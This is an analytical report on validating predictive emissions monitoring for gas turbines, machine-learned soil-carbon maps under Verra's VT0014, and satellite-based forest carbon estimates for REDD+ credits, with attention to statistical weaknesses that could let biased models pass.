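In the first case, the plant emits more than half its emission limit, so the ordinary formula applies: (5 + 3.07) / 50 is about 16%, within the 20% limit. The average difference of 5 is greater than 3.07, so the model fails the bias test and needs a correction factor of 1 + 5/45, or 1.11. Multiplying 45 by that factor gives 50. The rule works well here because it accepts a decent model and removes an error that favours the operator.

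Some bias can still go uncorrected if the model is noisy enough. A larger spread in the differences raises the confidence coefficient, which makes the bias test easier to pass but the relative accuracy test harder. Together, the two tests limit uncorrected bias at middle load to half the accuracy tolerance, which in the first case is 10% of the reference average, or 5 ppm.

The second model reads 30% low. The reference average of 40 ppm is less than half of 100 ppm, so the rule divides by 100, giving (12 + 2.31) / 100 = 14.3%. The model would fail badly if the rule divided by the reference average. Instead, it scores better than the first model, although its error is much larger in proportion. A continual-compliance system would then need a correction factor of 1.43, which would bring the reading back to 40 ppm. On the narrower interpretation of the rule, an excess-emissions system would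 need no correction.

The correction also does not cover every load. EPA's (2026) rule for new turbines limits emissions at part load to 150 ppm for smaller turbines and 96 ppm for larger ones. Suppose an operator gets approval to use a predictive system on a smaller turbine and certifies it at low load against the 150 ppm limit. If the turbine emits 60 ppm on average, the model predicts 33 ppm on average, and the differences between them have a standard deviation of 3 ppm, the relative accuracy is 19.5% and the model passes, even though its predictions are 45% too low. The bias test could miss this error even in a continual-compliance system, because it uses only data from the middle load.

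### When a low reading matters

The second plant's true value is 40 ppm, the model predicts 28, and the limit is 100, so the 12 ppm error doesn't affect whether the plant exceeded its limit. Requiring more accuracy would cost money without changing the finding, which is a reasonable argument for the exception.

The argument depends on emissions staying low, and on how the error behaves if they rise. If the model is always 12 ppm low, it will show an exceedance once the true concentration passes 112 ppm. If it is always 30% low, the true concentration could reach 142 ppm before the model showed an exceedance. Both models would give the same result in a test at 40 ppm. So a regulator who accepts the second model needs other evidence of how it behaves near the limit, such as development data from a period of high emissions.

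The error matters as soon as somebody adds up the readings. If the turbine emits 100 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year and the model reads 30% low, 30 tonnes will be missing from the emissions inventory and from any fee charged by the tonne. Federal emissions trading is less exposed because it has stricter rules for predictive systems. EPA had proposed applying Performance Specification 16 to trading programmes, but dropped the proposal after commenters objected. It didn't think the extra strictness was justified for ordinary compliance monitoring. Using a figure from ordinary compliance to count tonnes therefore relies on the model for more than the test established.

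Low readings could also affect future limits. When EPA decided to keep the 96 ppm part-load limit for larger turbines, it looked at the highest emission rates reported for recently built turbines. It had no gas-analyser data for turbines below a certain size, so it kept the existing 150 ppm limit for the smaller class. Modelled figures could one day supply that missing data, and if they were biased low, EPA might conclude that a tighter limit was easier to meet than it was.

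### What happens after certification

The system must check its sensors every day, for instance by comparing duplicate sensors or by predicting each reading from the others. If a sensor fails, the operator needs prior approval to substitute an estimated value. These checks protect the model's inputs, but the operator needs a stack measurement to detect a change in the relationship between those inputs and the emissions.

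In the first year, the operator checks the model every quarter against a portable analyser or a reference method, using at least three 30-minute measurements. Once a year, a full audit of at least nine runs replaces one of these quarterly checks. At the minimum durations, the checks and the audit total less than eight hours of measurement out of the 8,760 in a year. If the model passes all of them and the next yearly audit, a single mid-year check can replace the quarterly ones.

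The quarterly check might catch the second model. Its instructions are to divide the difference by the analyser's reading, which gives 12 out of 40, or 30%, a clear failure. But the rule's list of symbols seems to extend the substitution of the limit to quarterly checks, which would reduce the result to 12%, a pass. The yearly audit uses the relative accuracy formula, so the second model would pass again.

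Yearly audits also take place only at the plant's normal operating level, so a model that has become inaccurate at part load could keep its certificate for years. The rule protects against this through the original three-load test and a duty to recertify if the operator wants to run the plant in a new range. These protections are adequate for a plant that runs steadily but weaker for one that spends many hours starting up, shutting down or following electricity demand. The yearly audit leaves out the bias test, so a model that was unbiased at certification can later under-report emissions, within the audit's tolerance, without acquiring a correction factor.

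Discarding runs can also help a model pass. An operator can carry out extra runs and reject up to three at each load for a continual-compliance system, or three in total for an excess-emissions system, provided enough remain. The rule does not restrict the reasons for rejecting runs. In a hypothetical test of 12 runs at one load, the reference reads 50 ppm every time and the model is low by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 13, 14 and 15 ppm. With all 12 runs, the relative accuracy is 20.5% and the model fails, but rejecting the three worst runs lowers the figure to 14.2% and the model passes. A bias factor calculated from the remaining nine runs would also be too small, leaving the corrected readings about 5% low on average.

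The operator must report all the data, including the rejected runs, so a reviewer can redo the calculation in a few minutes. This is a good safeguard if reviewers use it. The operator may have a legitimate reason for rejecting a run, such as a leak in the sampling line, and a reviewer can ask for it.

Operators also know when the tests will happen, because the specification doesn't require surprise visits. Tuning the burners beforehand doesn't guarantee a pass, since the model still has to match the lower emissions of a freshly tuned turbine. It does mean that the test may say little about the turbine six months later. The operator has to mark the start and end of each run on the permanent record, which lets an inspector compare conditions during the test with those in the rest of the year. (Replacing the model with a gas analyser wouldn't remove the need for inspectors, because an operator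 can tamper with an analyser.)

Ageing equipment is the change most likely to make a model inaccurate if it was accurate when new. The rule lists turbine ageing as a possible reason to recertify but does not specify how many operating hours make a turbine aged, so the operator has to decide unless a check fails first. Once recertification is required, the operator has 60 operating days or 180 calendar days to comply, whichever ends sooner. The original rule required a new accuracy test whenever the operator replaced a sensor. The current text in eCFR requires one only if the sensor supplies a critical input and its replacement changes the output or scaling, or alters the training data.

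Drift isn't inevitable. Potts and colleagues cite a physics-based system that stayed accurate through two years of monitoring, and other models that explicitly account for ageing. For systems that don't account for it, the quarterly checks are the best protection. They would probably catch a large drift at normal load within months, but slow drift could stay within the 20% tolerance for much longer.

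### One measured turbine and 56 others

All these safeguards assume that someone measures emissions at the stack itself. Manufacturers would like to estimate a whole fleet's emissions with a model trained on a few turbines. Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, tried this with 57 gas turbines, only one of which had emissions measurements. Siemens Energy part-funded the work and employs one of the researchers.

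The researchers first trained a neural network to predict the next set of sensor readings, using operating data from turbines without emissions measurements. They then trained it to predict nitrogen oxides on the turbine that had those measurements. They built several versions from different random starting points, so that disagreement between them could serve as a warning. They also trained each version to produce a confidence score, with a target close to 1 when its error was small and 0 when its error was large.

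On the measured turbine, the model's more confident predictions were more accurate on average. The average error was 0.202 across all predictions, 0.117 for the most confident half and 0.070 for the most confident tenth. An operator could reasonably use the confidence measure to decide which readings from that turbine to check.

For the other 56, the researchers built a trust score. They trained a second model to predict the size of the error from four signals: the network's confidence, its stated uncertainty, the disagreement between versions, and how far current conditions were from those in the training data. They converted the predicted error into a score out of 100 and sorted predictions into high, medium and low trust. The ranking worked on the measured turbine, where the average errors in these groups were 0.22, 0.77 and 1.11. But of the 6,473 predictions, only 68 were in the medium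 group and four in the low group.

On the unmeasured turbines, medium trust was the most common result, with 128,825 of about 250,000 predictions, and another 9,346 were rated low. The score's treatment of more than half the fleet's predictions therefore rests on 72 examples from one machine. The change in proportions does count in the method's favour, because it detected that the other turbines were unfamiliar. The network's prediction intervals were also nearly eight times as wide on the unmeasured turbines, even for conditions it classed as similar to its training data.

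High trust also meant different things for the two groups. Among high-trust predictions, the network's uncertainty estimate averaged 0.66 on the unmeasured turbines and 0.32 on the measured one. An average of about one input per prediction fell outside the training range on the unmeasured turbines, compared with 0.08 on the measured one. Under Performance Specification 16, an input outside the operating envelope would disqualify the figure unless the operator had evidence to support a wider envelope.

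The trust score can't establish how far the predictions for the other 56 turbines are from their actual emissions. Potts and colleagues acknowledge this, and their table of results has no error figures for those turbines. Suppose one of them has worn burners and emits 10 ppm more than the measured turbine would with identical sensor readings. All the versions of the network would miss the extra 10 ppm, but because they learned from the same turbine, they could easily agree with one another, and the score might be high. The network does have a separate set of learned values for each turbine to capture individual differences, but without emissions measurements it can't learn how those differences affect nitrogen oxides.

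Performance Specification 16 defines relative accuracy by comparison with a reference method at the source, so a high trust score could not replace the test. Nine 21-minute runs on each of the 56 turbines would take about 176 hours of sampling, or three times that if the predictions were used for continual compliance. The score could help an operator decide which turbines to test first, but testing only those with low scores would not show whether the high scores were right.

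## Validating a machine-learned map of soil carbon

Soil carbon is harder to check than the gas in a smokestack because cores sample only a tiny part of a field, and a machine-learned map must estimate the rest. Verra's test for these maps, in force since August 2025, requires every project to check its map against cores from its own land. The test checks the map's estimates of how much carbon the soil holds, but credits depend on the increase in that amount. With 100 cores, a map would usually pass even if its error were as large as the example farm's entire five-year gain.

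### A small gain in uneven soil

The example farm's soil gains 1.5 tonnes of carbon per hectare in five years. Verra's *Estimating Organic Carbon Stocks Using Digital Soil Mapping* (VT0014, 2025), which contains the test, includes an illustration of a field holding 65 tonnes per hectare. If the example farm starts with a similar amount, the developer has to detect an increase of about 2.3%.

Soil carbon varies by far more than that within a few metres. In comments included in Verra's *Summary of Public Consultation*, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign put the standard deviation within a single 10-metre square in the US Midwest at about 8 tonnes per hectare. Averaging ten random cores from the square still leaves a typical error of 2.5 tonnes per hectare, which is more than the gain.

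Ploughing less can also change how tightly the soil packs. Carbon per hectare is calculated by multiplying the soil's carbon concentration by its density and the depth of the core. If the soil becomes 3% denser and its carbon concentration stays the same, a core taken to the same depth will show a gain of almost 2 tonnes per hectare. Verra's main methodology for farmland, VM0042, corrects for this by comparing equal masses of soil instead of equal depths. VT0014 lets the developer make that correction using densities predicted by a model, so an error in predicted density carries over into the carbon figure.

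### From satellite images to tonnes of carbon

Digital soil mapping predicts a soil property from information available everywhere on the map. The developer starts with cores whose location and carbon content are known, and matches each core with covariates such as the light the ground reflected to a satellite, the greenness of the plants, the elevation and slope, the long-term climate, recent weather and the farming practices used there. A machine-learning model, often a collection of decision trees or a neural network, learns which combinations go with high carbon. The developer then runs the model on every square of the map. The example farm has a million 10-metre squares.

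The satellite records only bare soil or whatever is growing on it, and the model infers the carbon 30 centimetres down. Elevation and soil type help explain why one place holds more carbon than another, but they don't change in five years. If the developer keeps the same model, only covariates that change over time, such as greenness, weather and farming practices, can make the second map differ from the first.

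Credits depend on the difference between the averages of two such maps, minus any change on control sites, where farmers continue their old practices. VT0014 also allows the map to supply only the starting stock for a process model.

### How process models differ

A process model simulates what happens in the soil. McConkey (2024), in *Review of the Validation Report of Ecosys*, explains that two such models, DayCent and DNDC, calculate carbon losses from the amount of organic matter in the soil and the rate at which it decomposes. In its simplest form, the calculation is

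yearly change = carbon added − k × carbon in the soil

where k is the fraction that decomposes each year. Suppose the soil holds 65 tonnes per hectare and k is 2% (an invented rate). The soil loses 1.3 tonnes in the first year, so if crops and manure add 1.6 tonnes, it gains 0.3. That is the example farm's average rate. Real process models divide the carbon into several pools and simulate water and nitrogen too.

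A process model predicts the change in soil carbon directly from what the farmer does, and the developer can run it again with the old practices to estimate the baseline. But if an equation in the model overstates the benefit of cover crops, every farmer who plants them will receive too many credits.

Verra's *VMD0053 Model Calibration, Validation, and Uncertainty Guidance* (2025) covers process models separately. Perennial, the soil-mapping company that developed VT0014, compared VMD0053 with VT0014 in its replies to the consultation. Under VMD0053, the developer has to show that the model reproduces measured changes in soil carbon over several years, but the measurements can come from published experiments on other land. VT0014 requires measurements from the project's own land, but tests the carbon stock only at single dates. VMD0053 also allows a developer whose model fails the prediction-interval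 test to ask for a waiver, which VT0014 does not.

### What VT0014 requires

The map can be built with data from any source, including synthetic data such as the output of a process model. But the validation cores must all be taken from the project area or its control sites, after the project's start date, from the prescribed depth and in the right season. They should be a random sample, and a developer who can't take one has to justify treating the unsampled places as if they had been left out at random.

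An earlier Verra draft required sampling within six weeks of the date the map represents. Boomitra, which has enrolled more than 100,000 farmers in one Indian project, objected that with so many farmers it needs over six months just to gather the information for planning the sampling. Verra now asks only that sampling take place in the same season as the map date.

Validating a map with local soil cores is better than relying on evidence from elsewhere. A model's good results in Iowa don't count as evidence that it works in Punjab, and when new farms join a project, the developer has to show that the map is valid there too. Seqana, a German company that was otherwise critical of the draft, said this solved a problem of representativeness in VMD0053.

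The developer must validate the map by the time of the project's first verification and at least once every five years after that. To claim credits between validations, the developer has to recalibrate the model with new samples. The draft required at least 10% as many samples as the previous validation, but the final version requires only a sufficient number. The developer also has to report the recalibrated model's results on the pass tests, but according to Perennial's replies, the auditor doesn't review them until the next full validation. An error in the credits issued between validations could go unnoticed for years.

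The map passes if it meets three criteria:

- R², the share of the variation between cores that the map explains, is greater than zero.
- At least 90% of the validation cores fall within the model's 90% prediction intervals.
- The average prediction error is "not significantly different from zero" in a two-tailed t-test at the 5% level.

Verra's *Corrections to VT0014 Estimating Organic Carbon Stocks Using Digital Soil Mapping, v1.0* (October 2025) fixed units and example code but did not change these criteria.

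### R² above zero

VT0014 defines R² as

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences between the cores and their average)

A map that assigned the average value to every core would score zero, and a less accurate map would score below zero. A map can therefore meet the criterion by doing only slightly better than that average. Several commenters wanted a stricter criterion.

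Requiring a higher R² wouldn't reveal much about how well the map measures change. Suppose that carbon measurements on the example farm vary between cores with a standard deviation of 20 tonnes per hectare, and that the map's errors have a standard deviation of 15 (both figures are invented). R² is then 0.44, close to the 0.487 for individual samples that Perennial reports for one of its maps in SCS Global Services' *Independent Expert Report* (2025). If the map overestimates every core by an extra 1.5 tonnes per hectare, R² falls only to 0.43. An error equal to the entire gain barely affects R² because R² depends mainly on differences between places.

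Indigo Ag, another soil-carbon company, gave an example of how a developer could exploit this. A model might explain 90% of the variation in carbon, with 88 percentage points coming from fixed features such as soil type and only 2 from satellite data that change each year. The model would look excellent, but the calculated carbon gain would depend on the 2 points, which nobody had tested separately. The developer could build many such models and submit the one that earned the most credits. Indigo has an interest because it helped write the first version of VMD0053, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

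Perennial replied that every model must still pass validation against independent cores. But if many models pass, a developer can still choose the one that shows the largest gain. In the earlier example, a developer who chose the highest of 20 independent specifications overstated the gain by 0.93 tonnes per hectare on average. If all of that excess came from the second map, the map would pass the bias test described below about 91% of the time with 100 cores. The validation report doesn't have to include the models that the developer tried and dropped.

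### Intervals that are wide enough

The second criterion checks whether the model's stated uncertainty matches its actual errors. With errors of 15 tonnes, a correct 90% prediction interval extends about 25 tonnes on either side of the prediction. A developer who claims much more precision than that will fail this criterion.

However, a model with exactly correct intervals will also fail often. Of 100 independent cores, 10 on average should fall outside their intervals, and the model fails if chance puts 11 or more there. This happens 42% of the time, and the rate approaches 50% as the number of cores grows. The University of Illinois pointed out this problem before Verra adopted the test.

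A developer can easily solve this by making the intervals wider. If they extend 29 tonnes instead of 25, they will contain about 95% of the cores in the long run, and the chance of passing with 100 cores rises from 58% to 99%. VT0014 sets no maximum width, so a map could pass with intervals too wide to help anyone decide how much carbon a particular field contains.

### A bias as large as the whole gain

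Bias matters most for the number of credits, and the test for it is the weakest of the three. It asks whether the average error across the cores is larger than chance would easily explain. The answer depends on the typical error of that average, called the standard error. With 100 cores and a standard deviation of 15,

standard error = 15 / √100 = 1.5 tonnes per hectare

In a test on 100 cores, the map fails only if its measured average error exceeds about 3 tonnes per hectare in either direction, which is twice the farm's five-year gain. If the map's true bias is 1.5 tonnes per hectare, the measured average error will usually be between 0 and 3, so the map passes 83% of the time. Detecting the same bias four times in five would take about 780 cores.

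| Validation cores | Standard error (tonnes per hectare) | Chance of passing with a bias of 1.5 | Chance of passing with a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.0 | 92% | 95% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 83% | 95% |
| 400 | 0.75 | 49% | 93% |
| 780 | 0.54 | 20% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 0.34 | 1% | 85% |

An unbiased map passes 95% of the time, so with 100 cores the test can hardly distinguish a bias of 0.3 tonnes from no bias. If a bias that size appeared only in the second map, it would produce the 11,000 unearned credits calculated earlier. Detecting this bias 80% of the time would take about 19,600 cores, or nearly two per hectare.

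The table also shows that a developer is more likely to pass by taking fewer cores. Under EPA's relative accuracy formula for turbines, by contrast, a small or noisy set of runs makes the test harder to pass. The University of Illinois called VT0014's incentive perverse. Other commenters asked what would stop somebody from manipulating the validation data, for instance by spreading manure where the cores will be taken. Perennial replied in part that a small or manipulated sample would be unlikely to pass, but a small sample is more likely to pass the bias test.

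The draft included a formula, as guidance, for the number of cores. The University of Illinois interpreted it as aiming for an 80% chance of detecting a bias as large as the expected five-year gain. On the example farm, whose credits are worth $1.65 million, that requires about 780 cores, or one for every 13 hectares. The university considered even this a weak test. Verra removed the formula, and the final version sets no minimum number of cores.

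Perennial gave three reasons for not requiring a particular chance of detecting bias. It said that soil maps are usually very accurate at a single date, so estimating the uncertainty correctly probably matters more than the bias test. It also said that nobody has worked out how to balance the cost of more cores against the harm from undetected bias, or knows the size of the effect in advance. The point about cost is fair, but the one about accuracy is weaker, because a map can be very accurate for a stock of 65 tonnes and still be off by 1.5 tonnes.

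Verra could set a maximum acceptable bias, as Indigo suggested, without knowing the effect in advance. The developer would then have to show that the map's bias was below that maximum, and a developer who took too few cores would fail. With a maximum of 1.5 tonnes and the usual statistical standard, an unbiased map of the example farm would need about 860 cores to pass four times in five.

Seqana made a related criticism that is partly right. Credits can depend on four estimates, one for the project and one for its control sites at each of two dates. Seqana calculated that if all four were biased, there would be a 59% chance of at least one passing its test, even if each test had an 80% chance of catching the bias. But one failed test stops the crediting, and it is very unlikely that all four would pass. TheChance that a single biased estimate passes is more useful, and it is 20% on Seqana's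 assumption and 83% with 100 cores on the example farm. Seqana was right that a programme should worry mainly about missing a real bias. The test's 5% level limits only the chance of failing a good map.

### Do deductions make up for it?

Perennial's main answer to these criticisms is that uncertainty costs the developer money. VM0042 deducts credits according to the variance of the estimated change, so a developer with very wide intervals should receive fewer credits.

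This works only if the developer correctly estimates how errors in different places are related. VT0014's recommended procedure takes many random pairs of locations and calculates

variance of the map's average = average of (σ₁ × σ₂ × ρ)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the model's stated standard deviations at the two places and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Even a very small correlation matters. With a standard deviation of 15 everywhere and an average correlation of 0.01, the variance is 2.25, so the standard error of the map's average is 1.5 tonnes per hectare. If the average correlation is 0.001, the standard error is only 0.47.

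In the first case, widening the intervals by a fifth raises the standard error from 1.5 to 1.8 tonnes, which should count heavily against a project with a gain of 1.5 tonnes. If the developer reports no correlation, the calculated variance is close to zero however wide the intervals are, so widening them barely penalises the project.

The developer estimates the correlation with a variogram, a graph of how much the errors at two places differ as the distance between them increases. SCS Global Services, an auditing firm that reviewed the tool, asked what would happen if the variogram showed no spatial pattern. Perennial confirmed that the stated uncertainty would be smaller, and said that a reviewer should be suspicious of such a claim from a small sample. The University of Illinois modified Perennial's example code to make it more realistic, and regularly got variograms that met the requirements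 despite fitting the data poorly.

The deduction also leaves out any bias that the test missed, because the variance formula assumes the map is right on average. The university proposed accounting for the measured average error and its uncertainty in the final figure, instead of treating a pass as proof of no bias. Seqana wanted Verra to permit methods that use randomly placed cores to correct the map's average. Perennial replied that the tool doesn't use that approach.

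### Does the bias cancel out?

A map that is 1.5 tonnes too high at both dates still gives the right gain. Much of the bias in a soil map probably cancels in this way, for example if it comes from slightly high laboratory measurements or from a consistent model error on one soil type. The bias test could therefore reject a map whose errors would not affect the credits.

VT0014 builds this into its formula for the variance of the change:

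variance of change = V₁ + V₂ − 2ρ√(V₁V₂)

Here V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two map averages, and ρ is the correlation between the errors at the two dates. If each average has a standard error of 1 tonne, the standard error of the change is 1.41 tonnes when the errors are uncorrelated and 0.45 tonnes when their correlation is 0.9.

But the errors that matter most are the ones that change between the two dates. For example, the model described earlier, which treats winter greenness as a sign of carbon, overstates only the second stock if the fields are bare in the first winter and covered in the second. Control sites help with errors that affect all the land alike, such as those caused by an unusually wet year, but they don't remove this one, because the farmers there haven't planted cover crops. The developer may also have recalibrated the model between the two dates, which can change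 its bias.

The formula wouldn't reveal such an error if the error were the same at every location. When cores come from the same places at both dates, VT0014's method for measuring the correlation uses how errors differ between locations. Adding 1.5 tonnes to every prediction on the second map leaves those differences unchanged, so the calculated uncertainty could be small even if the whole gain were false.

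### When the map fails

A developer whose map fails validation can recalibrate it and try again. Perennial describes the choice as abandoning the project or recalibrating "until passage occurs". VT0014 says users "must avoid fitting the model to the validation set" once they know what is in it, and must keep the validation data independent. But it says only that recalibration "may require additional sampling", so new soil cores are not compulsory.

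A biased map can pass validation even when it is tested against fresh cores. With 100 cores, a map with a bias of 3 tonnes per hectare, twice the true gain, has about an even chance of passing. If recalibration doesn't reduce the bias, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts, each with new cores, is 87%.

The ban on fitting to the old cores is hard to enforce if the developer reuses them for validation. An engineer who knows that the map read 3.2 tonnes too high can keep trying settings until the error falls below 3 tonnes. An anonymous commenter told Verra that overfitting looked almost inevitable if developers reused the validation set.

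Cross-validation has a similar weakness. The developer repeatedly holds back some of the cores, trains the model on the rest and tests it on those held back. VT0014 allows several versions, including one that holds back a single core at a time. The same commenter reported evidence from its own studies that sophisticated soil maps mostly reproduce values from nearby cores and make little use of the satellite data. If so, holding back one core while training on its neighbours would make the map look more accurate than it is, as in the earlier case of two cores per field. VT0014 permits holding back whole areas together, which is a harder test, but doesn't require it.

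The best protection is the requirement to keep all code and data under version control and provide them on request. The Climate Action Reserve's *Model Requirements and Guidance for SEP Projects* (2022), which covers process models in a US credit programme, requires a new version number whenever any model file changes. A reviewer with a complete version history could see how many versions the developer tested and whether the last changes came after a failure.

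### Who wrote the test and who reviews the maps

Perennial developed VT0014 with support from TerraCarbon, a consultancy. Verra used a review by six outside experts and a more limited audit by SCS Global Services in place of its usual full assessment by an auditor. Perennial hired both the experts and SCS.

*Independent Expert Report* (Kachelmeyer, Kane and colleagues, 2025) describes 15 months of review, including a three-day workshop in Colorado. The six experts proposed the three pass criteria and recommended that developers not be allowed to predict changes in carbon directly. Two of them had previously worked at TerraCarbon, and another, Alexandre Wadoux, co-wrote the variance method that VT0014 accepts without further justification. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field as specialised as soil mapping, and the report discloses the TerraCarbon connections. Still, the experts who proposed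 the criteria also confirmed that the finished tool was sound. The most detailed statistical criticism came from the public consultation, and the developer wrote the replies.

An independent modelling expert must also review each project's map. The auditor hires the expert from a pool approved by Verra. Candidates need at least five years of relevant experience and two references, and must disclose any affiliations that could compromise the review. The expert examines the calibration data, confirms where the validation cores came from, reviews the variogram and checks that the map passed the three tests. The auditor makes the final decision, and Verra publishes the developer's validation report and the expert's assessment.

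The expert also has to decide whether there are enough cores. Under VT0014, the number is sufficient if the model meets the three criteria and the sample is in line with the applicable methodology. Since a smaller sample makes the bias test easier to pass, the first condition gives the expert little reason to ask for more cores. The expert, or anyone else who has the number of cores and the standard deviation of the errors, can also work out what size of bias the sample could have detected. For a simple random sample, those two numbers give the standard error. If the standard error is about as large as the claimed gain, passing the bias test is very weak evidence that the gain is real.

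### Can the maps detect change?

The people who commented on VT0014 disagreed about whether soil maps can measure change in carbon over time. Indigo wrote that the evidence for this was limited. The Nature Conservancy, an environmental group, warned that a map could pass validation for carbon stocks and still give a highly inaccurate estimate of the change. Another commenter said process models were better at predicting change because they represent biological processes. Perennial answered that there was no evidence that process models were more accurate, and pointed to weather forecasting as a field where data-driven methods have overtaken models based on known processes. However, weather forecasters can check each prediction a few days later, while soil mappers may have to wait five years.

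Perennial's own accuracy figures are for soil carbon stocks. R² for the map it described to SCS rose from 0.487 for individual samples to 0.811 for whole fields, which is a good result for distinguishing carbon-rich fields from carbon-poor ones. VT0014's reading list includes studies that mapped soil carbon in Argentina and at several dates in Australia. Maps for several dates can provide an estimate of change, but testing that estimate requires taking cores from the same places at both dates and comparing the measured changes with the predicted ones.

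Indigo asked Verra to require this comparison. Perennial argues that validating the stock at each date is already a strict test, and that the uncertainty deduction will penalise a map too imprecise to detect a change. Viresco Solutions, a consultancy, suggested taking more samples at the first verification, because that may be when a developer discovers that the model can't predict change adequately.

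Validation every five years could eventually supply the missing data if developers return to the same places, but VT0014 doesn't require them to. A project that first validated its map in late 2025 has until late 2030 to validate it again.

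## Estimating forest carbon and the deforestation that did not happen

A developer who sells credits for protecting a forest needs two estimates. One is how much carbon a hectare of the forest holds, which a field crew can check by measuring trees. The other is how much forest people would have cleared without the project. Nobody can measure that, because it didn't happen. Before deductions,

credits = (hectares lost in the baseline − hectares actually lost) × tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare

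Carbon Market Watch's *Exposing the methodological failures of REDD+ forestry projects* (2023), a campaign group's briefing, gives the example of a 100,000-hectare forest that holds 300 tonnes per hectare and has a baseline loss of 1%, or 1,000 hectares, a year. (REDD+ stands for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation.) Suppose, using invented figures, that the forest actually loses 400 hectares a year and would have lost 500 without the project. The developer receives 180,000 credits a year for 600 hectares of avoided loss, but the project saves only 100 hectares, which prevents 30,000 tonnes of emissions. If the baseline were correctly set at 500 hectares and the carbon estimate were 20% too high, the developer would receive 36,000 credits. The baseline error accounts for 150,000 of the 180,000 credits in this example, whereas an error in the carbon estimate changes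 the credits only in proportion.

### From laser pulses to tonnes of carbon

Field crews measure the trunks and heights of the trees in a plot, and an allometric equation converts the measurements into an estimate of biomass. This is the most accurate method available, but plots are expensive and cover little area.

Lidar covers more area, using an instrument on an aircraft or satellite that fires laser pulses and times their return. Part of each pulse bounces off the top of the canopy and part off the ground, and the difference in return times gives the height of the forest. Flying lidar over a whole region is also expensive, and lidar satellites sample only separate spots. Ordinary satellite images and radar cover whole regions but depend on height only indirectly. Mapmakers therefore train a model on places that have both lidar and images, then use it to predict height from the images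 alone.

*Wall-to-wall maps of canopy height and aboveground carbon across the Atlantic Forest* (2026) describes a recent example from Brazil. The researchers trained a neural network on optical images, two kinds of radar and elevation data, using 58,800 square kilometres of airborne lidar from São Paulo state to train and test it. They then converted height into carbon with a power law fitted to 124 field plots:

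carbon per hectare = a × heightᵇ

Height explained 76% of the variation in carbon between the plots, which is good for a single variable. But the conversion can magnify errors in height. If the exponent b is 1.5 (an invented value), a map that underestimates height by 20% will underestimate carbon by 28%.

The elevation data come from images taken between 2006 and 2011, and over closed forest they follow the top of the canopy at that time. They help the network predict the height of old forest that is still standing but, like soil maps, they contain no information about later changes, such as growth or clearing.

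### Too high in sparse forest, too low in dense forest

Once leaves cover the ground, extra wood underneath hardly changes an optical image. Longer-wavelength radar penetrates further into the canopy, but its signal also levels off as biomass increases. Mapmakers call this saturation. In practice, according to Huang (2026) in *Why nature-based projects get overcredited*, estimates based on the light a canopy reflects tend to be too high in young forest and too low in dense, mature forest. Huang works for the credit registry Isometric, which requires field measurements from every forest project at least every five years.

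There is a statistical reason too. A model that minimises its average squared error will predict values close to the overall average wherever its inputs contain little information. If the model is right on average and the data follow a bell curve, then for forests that truly hold T tonnes per hectare,

average prediction = m + R² × (T − m)

where m is the average for all forests and R² is the share of the variation that the model explains. Take an average of 150 tonnes and an R² of 0.6, both invented. Forest that holds 50 tonnes will come out at 90, and forest that holds 250 will come out at 210. The map has no overall bias, yet a developer who protects only sparse forest would get credit for 80% more carbon per hectare than is there. A reviewer can find this by sorting the test plots by measured biomass and checking the average error in each group.

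The same compression affects projects that regrow forest. If a forest grows from 50 to 100 tonnes per hectare, the map will show 90 to 120, a gain of 30 instead of 50, and the developer will receive fewer credits. But a developer who measures the starting stock with plots and the later stock with the map will report a gain of 70. Anyone judging a reported gain should therefore ask whether the developer used the same method at both dates.

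### Testing a map on nearby plots

Plots close together usually hold similar amounts of carbon, so testing a map on plots next to its training plots has the same weakness as testing a soil model on the second core from each field.

Ploton and colleagues (2020) showed how large this effect can be in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They used inventory data on 11.8 million trees in central Africa to train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on satellite images and environmental data. The model seemed to explain more than half of the variation in biomass when they tested it on plots held back at random, but it explained almost none when the test plots were well away from the training plots. The satellite data had contributed very little, which could not be seen from the random test alone.

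The Atlantic Forest network is a better model with much better training data, and its accuracy fell by less when the researchers tested it elsewhere. Its average error in height was 2.26 metres on held-out patches of the São Paulo survey. At three sites with separate lidar surveys, the errors were 2.82, 3.48 and 5.47 metres. The largest error was at Rio Claro, which is also in São Paulo state, so distance from the training data can't be the whole explanation. The old eucalyptus stands and native vegetation there average 28 metres in height, and saturation reduces accuracy most in unusually tall forest.

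A global height map from Meta and the World Resources Institute did worse on the same land. Its average error was 4.14 metres on the held-out patches and 13.23 metres at Rio Claro, where it read 42% low. With the invented exponent of 1.5, that would understate carbon by 56%. (These average errors ignore direction, so a reviewer still needs to ask for the bias.)

Researchers at Stanford, Brown and Planet Labs tested their 30-metre forest maps in 2025 against field data and products from NASA, the European Space Agency and others. The Stanford Woods Institute for the Environment reports strong agreement at national and global scales. That should reassure a government estimating its national forest carbon, but it doesn't show that the maps are accurate for a developer's much smaller project, because local errors can cancel out in a national total. Agreement with other satellite products is also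 weaker evidence than agreement with field plots, because those products may saturate in the same forests.

A sensible test of a carbon project's map uses whole blocks of land held back from training, about as far from the training plots as most of the project is. Testing on blocks much further away can make a useful map look worse than it is.

### Plots leave room for choice too

Developers can choose the equations that turn tree measurements into carbon. The Berkeley Carbon Trading Project's *Quality assessment of REDD+ carbon credit projects*, a 2023 review funded by Carbon Market Watch, examined the four Verra methods behind almost all REDD+ credits at that time. It reported that the highest estimate of above-ground biomass from a set of permitted equations was 80% above the lowest. Estimates of root biomass differed by 193%.

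Developers' figures for total carbon were 23–30% above the average of the reviewers' own estimates. One project's equation for converting plot measurements into carbon came from a paper about nutrients in water. The reviewers asked for the forest data behind 12 projects, but none of the developers agreed to share them. A biased equation can also affect a modelled map, because the model is trained on carbon estimates calculated from plot measurements. Testing the map against more plots won't reveal the error if their carbon was calculated with the same equation.

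### The older fixed projection

Most REDD+ credits so far are based on forecasts made before the project began. The developer chooses a reference region that is supposed to resemble the project area, measures how much forest it lost over roughly the previous ten years, and projects that loss forward. The forecast typically stays fixed for ten years. If beef prices fall or the government starts enforcing its forest laws during that time, clearing may slow everywhere, and the developer will earn credits for the slowdown.

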